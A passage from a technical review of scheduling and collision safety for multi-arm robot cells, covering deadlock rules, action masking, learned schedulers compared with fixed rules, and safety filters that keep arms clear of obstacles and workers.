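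A learning agent can choose the next job, with action masking to remove forbidden choices. The mask prevents only the errors covered by the rules its designer wrote. A rule against sending an arm into an occupied zone can prevent a collision, while a rule against picking up from an empty fixture only saves time. A mask on jobs also can't correct a bad joint movement, which requires a filter at a lower level of control.

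The learner can instead set the priorities by ranking the robots at each decision based on what it observes. An interlock or planner still keeps the robots apart. RoboBallet has no separate priority rule because a single policy moves all the arms.

| Method | What it decides | Does it prevent collisions between arms? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Which arm always goes first | No, it only orders the work |
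| First in, first out | Which request comes first | No, it only orders the work |
| Zone interlock | Whether an arm may enter a zone | Yes, if the zones cover the shared space and the arms keep to them |
| Planning one after another | The path and timing of each arm | Yes, if the arms keep to the planned timing |
| Action masking | Which choices the learner has | Only where the mask's conditions describe the collision |
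| Learned priority | Which arm goes first in the present situation | No, it only orders the work |

### Two arms, two zones and a deadlock

A single zone for the whole table wastes time when the arms work on opposite sides, so the integrator might divide the table into a left and a right zone. Suppose each arm has to set down a milled casting on its own side and then reach across for a raw one. Each step takes 3 seconds. While an arm reaches across, its forearm still covers its own side, so it has to keep that zone.

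At the start, the left arm reserves the left zone and the right arm reserves the right zone. Three seconds later, each arm requests the zone that the other holds. Neither arm releases its own zone, so neither can continue. This is a deadlock, a state in which each robot waits for another and none can move. The interlock has prevented a collision, but production has stopped and someone may have to enter the cell to free the arms.

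Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, uses a classic analysis of the problem, which Coffman and colleagues published in 1971 for computer systems. A deadlock requires four conditions:

1. Only one robot can use a zone at a time.
2. Robots keep the zones they hold while they wait for more.
3. Nothing can take a zone away from a robot before it has finished.
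4. The waiting robots form a circle, in which each waits for a zone that the next one holds.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock. A fixed order for claiming zones removes the circular wait. If an arm that needs both zones must always claim the left one first, both arms begin by requesting the left zone. The controller gives it to the left arm, and the right arm waits beside the table without holding either zone. The left arm then claims the right zone, finishes after 6 seconds and releases both. The right arm does its job in the next 6 seconds.

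The same method works for any number of arms and zones. The integrator numbers the zones, and an arm may claim only a zone with a higher number than any it already holds. The arms can't end up waiting for each other in a circle, because the zone numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the first one. The method loses some time because an arm may have to claim a zone early. In the example, the right arm has to occupy the left zone for 3 seconds before it needs it.

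A more flexible controller can accept claims in any order but refuse any that would make it impossible for all the arms to finish. Edsger Dijkstra's banker's algorithm works this way. In the example, the controller would give the left arm the left zone and then refuse the right arm's claim to the right zone. This requires a list, made in advance, of every zone that each arm might need. Müller notes that this is often unpredictable in real systems. A fixed robot program has a known set of zones, but a learned policy that chooses its jobs as it runs may not.

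The controller can also let deadlocks happen, detect them and order an arm to back out. If both arms back out and try again at the same moment, they may enter a livelock, repeating these moves indefinitely without making progress.

None of these measures ensures that every arm gets a turn. Suppose the left arm has strict priority and the cell must never delay it. The right arm may enter only if it can finish before the left arm comes back. If the left arm is away for 5 seconds at a time and the right arm needs 6, the right arm waits forever. This problem is called starvation. It doesn't show in the left arm's output, which looks normal even though a finished casting is stuck in the other machine.

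FIFO would prevent this starvation, since the right arm would wait for at most one visit by the left arm. But it wouldn't prevent the deadlock in the two-zone example, where each arm is already first in the queue for the zone it needs and neither queue moves. A cell therefore needs separate rules to prevent deadlock and starvation, in addition to the interlock that prevents collisions.

### The Schwung group's robot cell

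Andreas Schwung's group at South Westphalia University of Applied Sciences in Soest, Germany, has applied reinforcement learning to this kind of shared station in several studies. The group presented a multi-robot handling station in 2017 and treated it as a scheduling problem. It later solved the problem with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The group tried both a central learner for the whole cell and distributed learners for each robot.

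Abdul Hameed, Khan and Schwung (2020) review this earlier work in *Curiosity Based Reinforcement Learning on Robot Manufacturing Cell* and object to its hand-designed rewards, which a designer must retune for every new cell. They do not mention any collision penalty, priority rule or response to a collision in that work.

In one study, two industrial robots, an Adept with four joints and an ABB with six, share a platform with two input stations, three machines and an output station. A learning agent decides which workpiece to move and where. Because the robots run software from different manufacturers, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a standard industrial control computer, coordinates their movements.

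Workpieces of one type go through machine 1 and then machine 2, while those of the other type go through machine 2 first. The simpler version of the cell has no buffers. If a workpiece of the first type is in machine 1 and one of the second type is in machine 2, each occupies the machine the other needs next, and the cell is deadlocked unless a robot can hold one workpiece while the other moves. Abdul Hameed and colleagues don't discuss this deadlock. Their more complex version adds a buffer after each machine, where a workpiece can wait.

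Instead of tuning a reward for every step, they gave the learner a reward for surprise. One network predicts what the cell will look like after an action, and the reward grows with the prediction error:

r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises the next state, φ̂(s′) is the prediction of that list, and η (eta) scales the reward. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5), the actual summary is (0.6, 0.2) and η is 1, the reward is 0.125. Once the network predicts the outcome correctly, the reward falls to zero, so the learner gains more by trying something else. Another network learns to infer the action from the summaries before and after it, which helps keep the features the robots can influence in the summaries.

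Researchers call curiosity an intrinsic reward because the learner generates it from its own predictions. The reward depends on novelty, whereas an intrinsic collision penalty depends on harm. If a designer trained joint movements with curiosity and no penalty, an arm's first collision could earn a reward because it was unexpected.

Abdul Hameed and colleagues avoid that problem because their learner moves workpieces rather than joints. But they don't specify a collision penalty, a priority rule or a procedure for handling collisions. Any protection against collisions would have to come from the PLC, whose interlocks they don't describe.

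Curiosity had mixed results as a scheduling method. The target was 20 workpieces of each type, and at first the robots managed only seven. When the target was raised in stages from 5 to 20, they reached 20 after about 78,000 training iterations. A technique that concentrates each update on the most important network weights cut this to about 5,000 and made the stages unnecessary. In the cell with buffers, the robots got no further than seven workpieces of each type, even after very long training.

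The researchers used the same curiosity module in both cells without redesigning it, which supports their claim that this kind of reward transfers. But the robots still had to train in the new cell, and the study doesn't compare their output with that of robots following a priority rule.

### Gantry robots against the nearest job

A gantry robot is a carriage with a gripper that travels on a rail above a row of machines. *Dynamic Scheduling of Gantry Robots Using Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (Zisgen, Miltenberger et al., 2023) compares a learned policy for one such robot with the rule of always taking the nearest job first. The simulated line had three processing steps, each with two identical machines, and no buffers.

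The learner received a reward of 5 for delivering a finished part and 2 for loading a machine correctly. It received a penalty of 1 for making two moves in a row without picking up or dropping anything. A simple mask blocked obviously useless actions, such as dropping a part from an empty gripper. Training ran for 20,000 episodes of 20 minutes each, or about nine months of simulated operation.

In 100 test runs, the robots moved 82 parts an hour under both the learned policy and the one-line rule, the best possible rate for that line. The learned policy fell one part short in two runs where parts arrived late. The results were also very similar with random machine breakdowns. The researchers report a slight advantage for learning in some other set-ups.

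Hinrichs (2024) extended the method from one carriage, where no collision between carriages was possible, to several. Each carriage had its own learner, and the study found that the learners came to cooperate although they trained independently. Zisgen and Hinrichs (2025), in *Simulation Study Analyzing the Generalization of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach*, tested how well such learners perform when the line changes. Each learner observes the position and current action of its neighbours. Its reward falls by 3 for waiting in another carriage's way and by 5 for an action that causes a collision.

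The collision penalty is small, only a third of the reward the carriages get for moving one part through a line with three steps. That reward totals 15 before discounting: 1 for each of four pick-ups, 2 for each of three machines loaded and 5 for the final delivery. Zisgen and Hinrichs point out that a designer could instead block actions that cause collisions. They report neither the number of collisions nor what the simulator does after one, so their results measure only productivity.

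The learners trained with carriages that travel at 2 metres per second and machines that need 20 seconds per part. Zisgen and Hinrichs then changed these conditions and compared the original policies with new ones trained for the changed line:

| Change to the line | Original policy, parts per hour | Retrained policy, parts per hour | Original as share of retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two carriages, speed cut by 25% | 105.4 | 110.4 | 95% |
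| Two carriages, speed halved | 85.1 | 96.1 | 89% |
| Two carriages, longer distances | 89.7 | 103.7 | 86% |
| Three carriages, machine times of 15 to 25 seconds | 96.4 | 100.6 | 96% |
| Three carriages, machine times of 15 to 40 seconds | 72.9 | 80.4 | 91% |
| Three carriages, unequal machines at each step | 58.9 | 113.9 | 52% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where one machine at a step might take 10 seconds and its partner 30. The average stayed at 20 seconds, but throughput was about half that of a retrained policy. Zisgen and Hinrichs attribute most of the failures to deadlocks, probably after several machines had broken down at once and left the carriages in situations that were rare in training. They leave out this result when they conclude that throughput in the larger line stays above 90 per cent of the retrained level.

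Halving the speed of three carriages also caused deadlocks, and about a third of the runs failed to reach a reasonable throughput. In these runs, the learners kept choosing wrong actions that blocked progress. A fixed order for claiming sections of the rail would apply whether or not the learner had met a situation before.

### Two arms against first in, first out

*Reinforcement Learning-based Scheduling of a Job-Shop Process with Distributedly Controlled Robotic Manipulators* (Jungbluth, Gafur and colleagues, 2022) studies a station more like the turntable cell. Two small UR3 arms, designed for use near people, carry five workpieces between five machines and two buffers. Each workpiece has its own sequence of machines, which makes this a job-shop problem. The learner either chooses which workpiece an arm moves next and whether it goes to a machine or a buffer, or makes the arm wait.

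Each arm's motion controller, not the learner, plans the arm's path and shares it with the other arm so that both can avoid a collision. If the arms block each other, a coordinator resolves the deadlock. The schedule allows 12 time steps for a normal transport and 20 if one arm has to pass over the other.

Workpieces can also deadlock when each occupies the machine that another needs. The reward discourages deadlock but doesn't prevent it. The penalty is 1.25 for trying to move a workpiece to an occupied station, 2.5 for an impossible action, such as one that would make the arms block each other, and 0.05 for waiting. A deadlocked run continues until it reaches a limit, so penalties accumulate and the learner can't avoid them by getting stuck early.

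Small rewards can have side effects. Delivering a workpiece to a machine earns a reward of 0.08, and delivering it to a buffer earns 0.04. In the learned schedule, the arms sometimes put a workpiece in a buffer even though its next machine was free. Jungbluth and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to do this because the buffer stop earns an extra 0.04, and they suggest reducing that reward.

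The learner was first trained on a single fixed problem. Its best schedule took 633 time steps, 16 per cent fewer than the 756 for FIFO. The comparison favoured FIFO, because its time was calculated without the restrictions on how the arms can move. The learned schedule ran successfully in a detailed simulation of the two arms.

New problems were much harder. After training on many random problems, the policy solved about 75 per cent of 200 new ones. Its schedules took just under 800 time steps on average, while FIFO's took around 670. Jungbluth and colleagues call the FIFO figure a lower bound on the time needed, but it can't be one, because the learned schedule beat FIFO on the fixed problem. Their other objection to the comparison is stronger, because the FIFO schedules ignored the arms' restrictions and the simulated arms couldn't carry them out.

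Neither method was ready for a factory. One produced schedules that the arms couldn't follow, and the other failed on a quarter of the problems. A first-in, first-out (FIFO) rule that followed the arms' restrictions and reserved machines in an order that prevents deadlock would have been a better baseline for measuring what learning adds.

### Sorting waste without a shared space

Learning did better against a stronger baseline in Jermann, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2024), *An Efficient Multi-Robot Arm Coordination Strategy*. They built a station at ETH Zurich where two arms pick river waste from a conveyor belt. For the baseline, they used a search procedure to find the best fixed rule for each arm. Under these rules, the first arm picks the item that takes the least time to pick, and the second picks the item that has travelled furthest along the belt, so that it catches what the first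 one misses.

The learned policy receives data on ten items at a time and on whether each arm is busy. Its reward is higher for large items that the camera has identified with high confidence and that the gripper is likely to grasp. Jermann and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated patterns of waste not used in training.

On a dense pattern, the learned policy picked 24.8 items a minute and the fixed rules picked 21.3, a gain of 16 per cent. On a sparse pattern, the gain was only 2 per cent because there were fewer choices to make. Each figure comes from a single pattern, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers also ran the policy on the physical station, which shows that it can work on hardware, but they give no picking rates for those runs.

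Jermann and colleagues assumed that the arms' workspaces don't overlap, so they didn't need to consider collisions between the arms. Separate workspaces are safer than any priority rule, but the turntable cell can't use them as long as both arms need the same fixtures.

### Action masking in an Opel cell

*Production Cell Operation Optimization by Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the clearest test of action masking. Pálvölgyi, Viharos and colleagues worked with engineers from Opel's plant in Szentgotthárd, Hungary, to simulate a production cell in which two handling units move parts between machines and cleaning stations. The learner chooses among 21 actions, which move a unit, transfer a part or make a unit wait.

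In an early version, the learner could choose impossible actions, such as placing a part with a unit that was still busy. The simulator then left the cell unchanged and applied a large penalty. The learner wasted much of its training on such choices, so the researchers added a mask that removes impossible actions. They combined it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

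Of the four algorithms tested, only masked PPO finished any products within the allotted number of steps. The other three, including ordinary PPO, had no mask. Masked PPO's average reward was 269.7, compared with 58.2 for ordinary PPO. Only the unmasked learners could be penalized for impossible actions, which artificially widens the gap in reward but not the difference in finished products.

Pálvölgyi and colleagues also tested masks that include more knowledge of the plant. One allows only actions that follow the plant's existing control rules. A hybrid mask allows the action given by those rules, if there is one, plus two other feasible actions. The hybrid gave the best training results, with an average reward of 59, compared with 41.5 for the plant's rules and 31.5 for the basic feasibility mask.

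Even so, the hybrid learner achieved only 82 per cent of the throughput of the plant's existing rules. It had earned a higher reward than the rules, which suggests that the reward was a poor measure of productivity. The researchers did find the results useful for suggesting changes to the rules, which may be a more realistic use of such a learner than replacing them.

In this cell, the mask rules out actions that are impossible at that moment. It doesn't prevent deadlocks, which can arise from a series of actions that are each feasible. The reward only penalises deadlocks, and when the penalties were too large, the handling units learned to stand still. Pálvölgyi and colleagues don't discuss collisions between the two units, so it is unclear whether the mask prevents them. For the turntable cell, the integrator could add the fixed order of zones to the mask so that the learner can't choose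 a claim that breaks that order.

### When learning the order pays off

Studies of mobile robots suggest that learning is most useful where space is tight. Müller tested four simulated robots in several warehouse layouts on a grid. In an open layout with parallel aisles, the planner A*, adapted for several robots, brought all of them to their goals in every test, while PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did so in 96 per cent. When some of the aisles became dead ends, A* succeeded in only 23 per cent of tests and PPO in all of them. Another planner, which calculates collision-free paths for all the robots before they move, succeeded in 33 per cent within its one-minute time limit.

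After training with four robots, the PPO policy kept a high success rate with up to eight, but it failed completely with more than seventeen. In a separate test across four layouts, a PPO policy trained on only one layout succeeded in 34 per cent of cases. Adding a second layout to the training raised this to 58 per cent. Each policy came from a single training run, so these differences are only indicative. A fixed rule is likely to be the better choice for a cell with two arms and a few zones, where an engineer can write down every possible conflict.

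Large warehouses have many conflicts between robots. *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* (Zewe, 2026) describes a system from MIT and the automation company Symbotic that uses learning only to set priorities among the robots. A neural network monitors the traffic and gives precedence to robots that are about to get stuck. A conventional planning algorithm then tells each robot how to move. In simulated warehouses that differed from those in training, the system delivered about 25 per cent more packages per robot than traditional algorithms and a random search.

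The system is far from use in a real warehouse, but having a network rank the robots and a planner find their paths would also suit a robot cell. If the network ranks the robots badly, some wait longer than necessary, but the planner still has to find paths that keep them apart.

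## Can unsafe motions be blocked before the arm moves?

When a policy sets the joint speeds directly, with no planner to keep the arms apart, a filter has to check each motion just before the motors carry it out. How well this works depends on how far ahead the filter predicts and how closely its model matches the cell.

### Three ways to correct an action

Suppose the left arm of the turntable cell is 0.1 metres from a fixture. The policy commands the arm to move towards it at 0.8 metres per second, but the arm can stop in time only if it is moving at 0.62 metres per second or slower.

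Action replacement replaces an unsafe command with one that the filter has already found to be safe, such as braking. Action projection changes the command as little as possible. If the safe limit is 0.62 metres per second, it lowers a faster command to that speed. A safe action space gives the policy only safe commands to choose from. For example, the policy might output a number between 0 and 1, which the controller scales to a speed between 0 and 0.62 metres per second. An output of 0.8 gives about 0.5 metres per second.

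*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that these methods require different amounts of information. Replacement requires the least, since it needs only a way to check whether the policy's command is safe and one safe alternative. Projection requires a mathematical description of the boundary between safe and unsafe commands. It fails if the search for the nearest safe command has no solution, which sometimes happened in the paper's experiments because of small numerical errors.

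Limiting a robot to safe actions requires knowing every safe command in each situation. This is easy for a short list of jobs, where each job can be tested and masked if unsafe. It is much harder for joint speeds, because a safe speed for one joint usually depends on how the others are moving. The version of masking that Krasowski and colleagues devised for continuous commands works only if the range for each command doesn't depend on the other commands.

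All three methods also need a model of the robot and its surroundings that allows for the largest possible errors, and sensors whose errors stay within known limits. Under these conditions, a filter will never accept an unsafe command, though it may reject some safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies that offered such guarantees, only three of which dealt with robot arms.

### Looking one step ahead is not enough

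An arm that moves at speed v, makes a decision every T seconds and brakes at a rate a needs a free path of

d = vT + v² / (2a)

Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.1 metres before the next decision and another 0.1 metres while braking, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop.

If the fixture is 0.15 metres away, a filter that checks only the next 0.1 seconds finds no collision, because the arm will still be 0.05 metres short of the fixture. Even if the arm then brakes fully, it hits the fixture at about 0.7 metres per second. A filter that included the braking distance would start braking one decision earlier, and the arm would stop 0.05 metres short of the fixture.

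The braking part of the distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2 metres per second, the arm needs 0.6 metres to stop, and two arms approaching each other, each at 1 metre per second, need 0.4 metres between them. Setting d to 0.1 metres and solving for v gives the limit of 0.62 metres per second in the earlier example.

In *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kiemel (2024) found that checking only one step ahead did little to prevent collisions. A simulated arm making random movements near moving obstacles collided after about three seconds on average. With a filter that checked only the next 0.1 seconds, it collided after 2.7 to 3.8 seconds. Most of these collisions were with the table or another part of the arm, so unpredictable obstacles were not the main cause.

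### Always keeping a way to stop

Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, include braking in every check. Their filter allows a motion only if the arms have a tested way to stop afterwards, which they call an alternative safe behaviour. For the two arms in the turntable cell, each decision would work as follows:

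1. A neural network receives the position, speed and acceleration of every joint, along with the arms' targets. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint.
2. The controller converts each number into an acceleration that respects the joint's own limits. If the permitted range is −2 to 6 radians per second squared, an output of 0 gives 2.
3. The controller calculates how both arms will move in the next 0.1 seconds and adds a braking trajectory that brings both to a stop.
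4. A physics simulator runs the whole motion and checks the distances between the arms and to everything around them. It can also check whether any motor would exceed its torque limit.
5. If the motion passes, the arms carry out the first 0.1 seconds and the controller stores the braking trajectory.
6. If the motion fails, the arms carry out the next part of the braking trajectory stored earlier.

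A failed check may only slow the arms briefly, because the network can choose a new motion at the next decision. This method gives a real arm the time and distance it needs to stop, whereas a simulator's freeze stops an arm instantly.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The arms start at rest, which is safe. They start moving only if they have a tested way to stop, and they stop that way if a later check fails. This holds for any output of the network, so the arms are as safe at the start of training, when the outputs are random, as they are at the end.

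The proof applies only if one controller moves all the arms, nothing else in the cell moves, and the simulator contains every obstacle in the right place. It would therefore not apply if a worker reached into the turntable cell.

Kiemel and Kröger tested the filter in simulated cells with up to three KUKA arms and on humanoid robots with up to four arms. Each test consisted of 900 eight-second episodes, or two hours of motion. They found no collisions with either random or trained networks.

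The filter rejects motions that would bring the arms within 10 millimetres of each other or an obstacle, but the trained industrial arms came within 6.2 millimetres of a collision and the four-armed humanoid within 1.9 millimetres. One reason is that the filter checks only 100 positions per second, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 millimetres between checks. The other is that it checks planned positions, which the arms don't follow exactly.

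The method therefore proves only that the planned motion is clear at the moments checked. To extend the proof to a physical cell, an engineer would have to show that the margin exceeds the largest possible error. Kiemel and Kröger showed in simulation experiments that a margin of 1 centimetre was enough, but they did not derive an upper limit on the error.

They also ran the filter on one physical KUKA arm. After training, they rotated a monitor so that it blocked the arm's target, and the arm braked in time. Only the filter, not the network, had information about the change. Kiemel notes that this works only if someone updates the simulator when an obstacle moves.

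The checks were fast enough for one arm and for a two-armed humanoid. Eight seconds of motion took at most 0.96 seconds of computing for the arm and 2.43 seconds for the two-armed humanoid. The four-armed humanoid needed up to 7.82 seconds, and some of its checks missed the 0.1-second deadline.

### When the obstacles move

A moving object can still hit a stationary arm, so Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) replace braking with evasive movement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*. They first train a separate network, the backup policy, only to avoid collisions. While the arm learns its job, the filter simulates the next motion followed by up to three seconds of evasion. If it finds a collision, the backup policy controls the arm for that step.

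They tested this in three simulated scenes. In one, a model space station and an asteroid circle the arm on fixed orbits. In another, balls fly at the arm from random directions. In the third, a person beside the arm reaches for random points and takes no notice of it. The table gives the average time until a collision when the arm's own movements are random:

| What the filter simulates | Orbiting objects | Thrown balls | Person | Computing time as a share of motion time |
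|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 0.1 seconds only | 2.7 s | 3.6 s | 3.7 s | 27–57% |
| Next 0.1 seconds, then braking | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s | Not reported |
| Next 0.1 seconds, then 0.5 seconds of evasion | 170 s | 64 s | 63 s | 119–205% |
| Next 0.1 seconds, then 2 seconds of evasion | Over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s | 235–474% |
| Next 0.1 seconds, then 3 seconds of evasion | Over 2,000 s | 116 s | 65 s | 290–673% |

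Looking further ahead helps most with the orbiting objects, because the filter can predict exactly where they will be. With the balls or the person, a single simulation covers only one of many possible futures, and three seconds of evasion gave worse results than two.

Evasion made collisions rarer overall, but the arm was no longer guaranteed to avoid fixed obstacles. With the braking filter, all the remaining collisions involved moving obstacles. With two seconds of evasion beside the person, 13 per cent of the collisions were with the table or the arm itself. The evasive path depends on what the person does, so the arm may follow a path that the filter never checked.

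The longer simulations also take more time to compute than the motion lasts, so they can't run on a real robot without faster hardware. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict the probability of a collision. They generated the training data by simulating random actions from random states, each followed by two seconds of evasion, and recording whether a collision occurred. The backup policy takes over when the predicted probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Computing time fell to between 9 and 19 per cent of motion time.

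The network is fast, but it can classify a dangerous motion as harmless. An arm trained to reach targets beside the simulated person collided every 96 to 191 seconds on average, depending on the settings. Even at 191 seconds, there would be about 150 collisions in an eight-hour shift, although a real person would probably dodge some. When the arm learned to drop balls into moving hoops in the same scene, the average time between collisions was more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, so a collision rate measured for one task does not reliably predict the rate for another.

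The researchers also ran the system on a physical KUKA arm, but the space station and asteroid were simulated. The experiment shows that the network is fast enough for a real arm, but it doesn't test whether sensors could locate a real moving object in time. Shields designed to protect people allow for the fastest movement a person could make, rather than predicting the most likely one.

### Permitted jobs in a welding cell

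If the learner only assigns jobs, engineers can check many possible conflicts before production starts. Wete, Greenyer and colleagues did this in *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production* (2024) for a simulated cell where four robots make 12 spot welds on a car's underbody. Most welds are within reach of several robots, so another robot can take over if one breaks down.

They first calculated the robots' trajectories and simulated them in pairs to find collisions. For example, one robot must not make weld 11 while another makes weld 0. They wrote these conflicts into a formal model of the cell, along with rules about the order of the welds and what happens after a breakdown. The model runs in Prism, a program that checks whether a system with random events meets stated requirements.

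At each decision, a controller uses the Prism model to list the permitted combinations of jobs. The learner chooses one and loses reward for every second that passes. This is action masking, and the mask comes from a model that engineers can check separately from the learner.

The method depends on a complete list of conflicts. Wete and colleagues describe running each pair of trajectories synchronously, but they don't mention testing delayed starts. Two arms that pass safely when they start together might collide if one starts half a second late.

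The reported verification result also concerns production, not collisions. Prism sampled 113 runs in about four seconds, and these supported the claim that the cell completes its cycle with a probability of at least 98 per cent. This is a statistical estimate, not a proof covering every possible run.

Wete and colleagues then simulated 2,000 cycles and found no violations of the safety rules. But these cycles ran on the same Prism model that supplied the permitted actions, so they couldn't reveal a conflict that the model omits. The researchers leave tests on real cells to future work.

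Learning made little difference to cycle time. The average cycle took 18.80 seconds with the learned policy and 19.04 seconds with random choices from the permitted list, a gain of 1.3 per cent. With random breakdowns, the gain was 3.5 per cent. The random choices were just as safe because the controller ensured safety.

### Moving along a constraint

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Huawei developed ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), which builds a safe action space for the robot's joints. The manifold is the surface formed by all the states that satisfy the constraints. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), the developers compare it to a sphere, where a point that always moves tangentially stays on the surface.

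Suppose the gripper has to stay at least 0.05 metres above the table. ATACOM turns this limit into an equation by adding a slack variable, μ. One way to write it is

z = 0.05 + μ²

where z is the gripper's height in metres. Since μ² can't be negative, the gripper is high enough whenever the equation holds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes how the controller then calculates the motion. In simplified form, it is

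(q̇, μ̇) = Nα − KJ⁺c

q̇ contains the joint speeds, μ̇ is the rate at which the slack variable changes, and α is the policy's action. The matrix N converts any action into motion along the surface. In the second term, c measures how far the arm has drifted off the surface, J⁺ converts this error into a correcting motion, and K sets the strength of the correction.

The correction is necessary because a digital controller works in steps. Suppose the gripper is at 0.06 metres, so μ is 0.1, and the policy reduces μ at a rate of 1 per second. To stay on the surface, the gripper has to start descending at 0.2 metres per second and slow down as it approaches the limit. A controller that updates every 0.1 seconds keeps the initial speed for the whole step, so the gripper ends up at 0.04 metres, a centimetre too low. With updates every 0.05 seconds, it ends up half a centimetre too low. The correction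 moves it back up, but only after the gripper has passed the limit.

The developers acknowledge that a digital controller can't eliminate violations entirely, although faster updates can make them as small as desired. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) proves that an arm close enough to the surface will converge to it, and that limited disturbances cause only limited violations. It also reports that a physical robot learned to play air hockey safely with this method. A small violation may be harmless if a mallet presses slightly on the table, but it could be serious if a gripper closes on a hand.

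ATACOM works best for constraints that depend only on what the robot controls, such as joint limits and distances to fixed obstacles. When other objects are moving, it can enforce safety at each step but not over a whole trajectory. Its developers give the example of prey that avoids every predator at each moment and still ends up surrounded. An arm between a fixture and an approaching second arm could get trapped in the same way.

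The 2022 study extends the method with learned functions that estimate distances to complex shapes, including in tasks with people, so an error in the estimate becomes an error in the constraint. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a newer version on three simulated tasks, one of them air hockey with a KUKA arm. In the air hockey task, collision avoidance means keeping selected parts of the arm above a minimum height, which protects the table but would not keep two arms apart.

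### Do filters make robots slow?

Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious filter may leave a robot nothing to do but stand still. Kiemel and Kröger measured how much work their braking filter cost a simulated two-armed humanoid that had to touch as many targets as possible in eight seconds:

| Filter in training | Filter in testing | Targets per episode | Episodes with collisions | Decisions replaced by braking |
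|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 18.57 | 64.8% | None |
| No | Yes | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |
| Yes, with rewards based on planned positions | Yes | 17.60 | 0% | 7.0% |

Adding the filter after training reduced the number of targets reached by 20 per cent. Including it in training limited the reduction to 13 per cent, because the network learned to avoid motions that the filter would block. Calculating rewards from planned positions removed a delay and cut the reduction to 5 per cent. Even this overstates the drop for a physical robot, because the unfiltered robot collided in almost two thirds of its episodes and a physical one would have had to stop.

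Torque checks can reduce performance more. With the motors' maximum torque cut by 40 per cent, adding a torque check reduced the number of targets reached by 8 per cent for one industrial arm and 27 per cent for two. A loss of more than a quarter would matter in a factory, though Kiemel and Kröger describe the effect as small in both cases. They had trained these networks without the torque check, so training with it might recover some of the loss.

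A filter can improve learning. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three correction methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. All three prevented every violation, and replacement earned the highest reward on average. On the drone task, learners that also received a small penalty whenever the filter replaced or projected an action earned more reward than unfiltered learners. But both tasks are much simpler than controlling two arms with a dozen joints.

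How well a filter prevents collisions also depends on its design. In a simplified version of the orbiting scene, Kiemel and colleagues compared their risk estimator with an older projection method that checks only one step ahead. With random movements, the risk estimator intervened in 7.1 per cent of decisions and the arm collided every 855 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 per cent and every 36 seconds for the projection method. After training, the arm with the risk estimator also reached 17 per cent more targets.

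Getting stuck is a more serious problem than a modest loss of speed. In Kiemel and Kröger's cell with three industrial arms, each with its own target, one arm reached 4.46 targets per episode and another only 0.20, or one every 40 seconds. The filter may not be the main cause, because the arms shared the work almost equally when they had to take turns. The reward counted progress by all the arms together, so the network could get a high reward even if one arm reached few targets.

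The arm facing the rotated monitor was more firmly stuck because its target was out of reach. Kiemel suggests testing a few similar motions before braking, which could help an arm that has another route. If there is no other route, the filter can only hold the arm still, and a separate program has to detect that the arm isn't making progress and assign it a different job or call an operator.

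## How can a robot be stopped before it reaches a person?

A controller that moves two arms can check their planned paths against each other before either arm moves, but it has no planned path for a worker. A worker at the turntable might reach for a casting, pull back because it is hot, or turn round to answer a colleague. A prediction of the most likely movement will usually be right, but when it is wrong, the arm can injure the worker.

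The alternative is to allow for every movement the worker could make. If a hand never moves faster than a certain speed, after a given time it is within a certain distance of where it started. The region within that distance is the hand's reachable set. Reachability analysis calculates such a region for each part of the worker's body and each part of the robot, and checks whether any of the worker's regions overlap any of the robot's before the robot has had time to stop.

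### How much space does a stop need?

Suppose the worker's hand moves at 2 metres per second and the left robot arm takes 0.25 seconds to stop. The hand covers 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 metres in that time. If the tracked position of the hand can be off by 2 centimetres, the controller has to allow for 0.52 metres.

The gripper is also moving. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that when the hazard moves towards the person, the two speeds add up. The distance needed when hand and gripper move straight towards each other is

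S = v_h(t_r + v_r/a) + v_r·t_r + v_r²/(2a) + e

Here v_h is the speed of the hand, v_r the speed of the gripper, t_r the delay before braking starts, a the braking rate and e the measurement error. With a delay of 0.05 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the distances are:

| Gripper speed | Time to stop | Hand covers | Gripper covers | Distance needed, with 2 cm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
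| 0.25 m/s | 0.10 s | 0.20 m | 0.02 m | 0.24 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 0.37 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.50 m | 0.15 m | 0.67 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.45 s | 0.90 m | 0.50 m | 1.42 m |

Slowing the gripper from 1 to 0.5 metres per second cuts the distance by 45 per cent, so speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows the robot before stopping it. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot's speed falls linearly across the scanner's warning field, so the robot runs at half speed when a person is halfway through the field.

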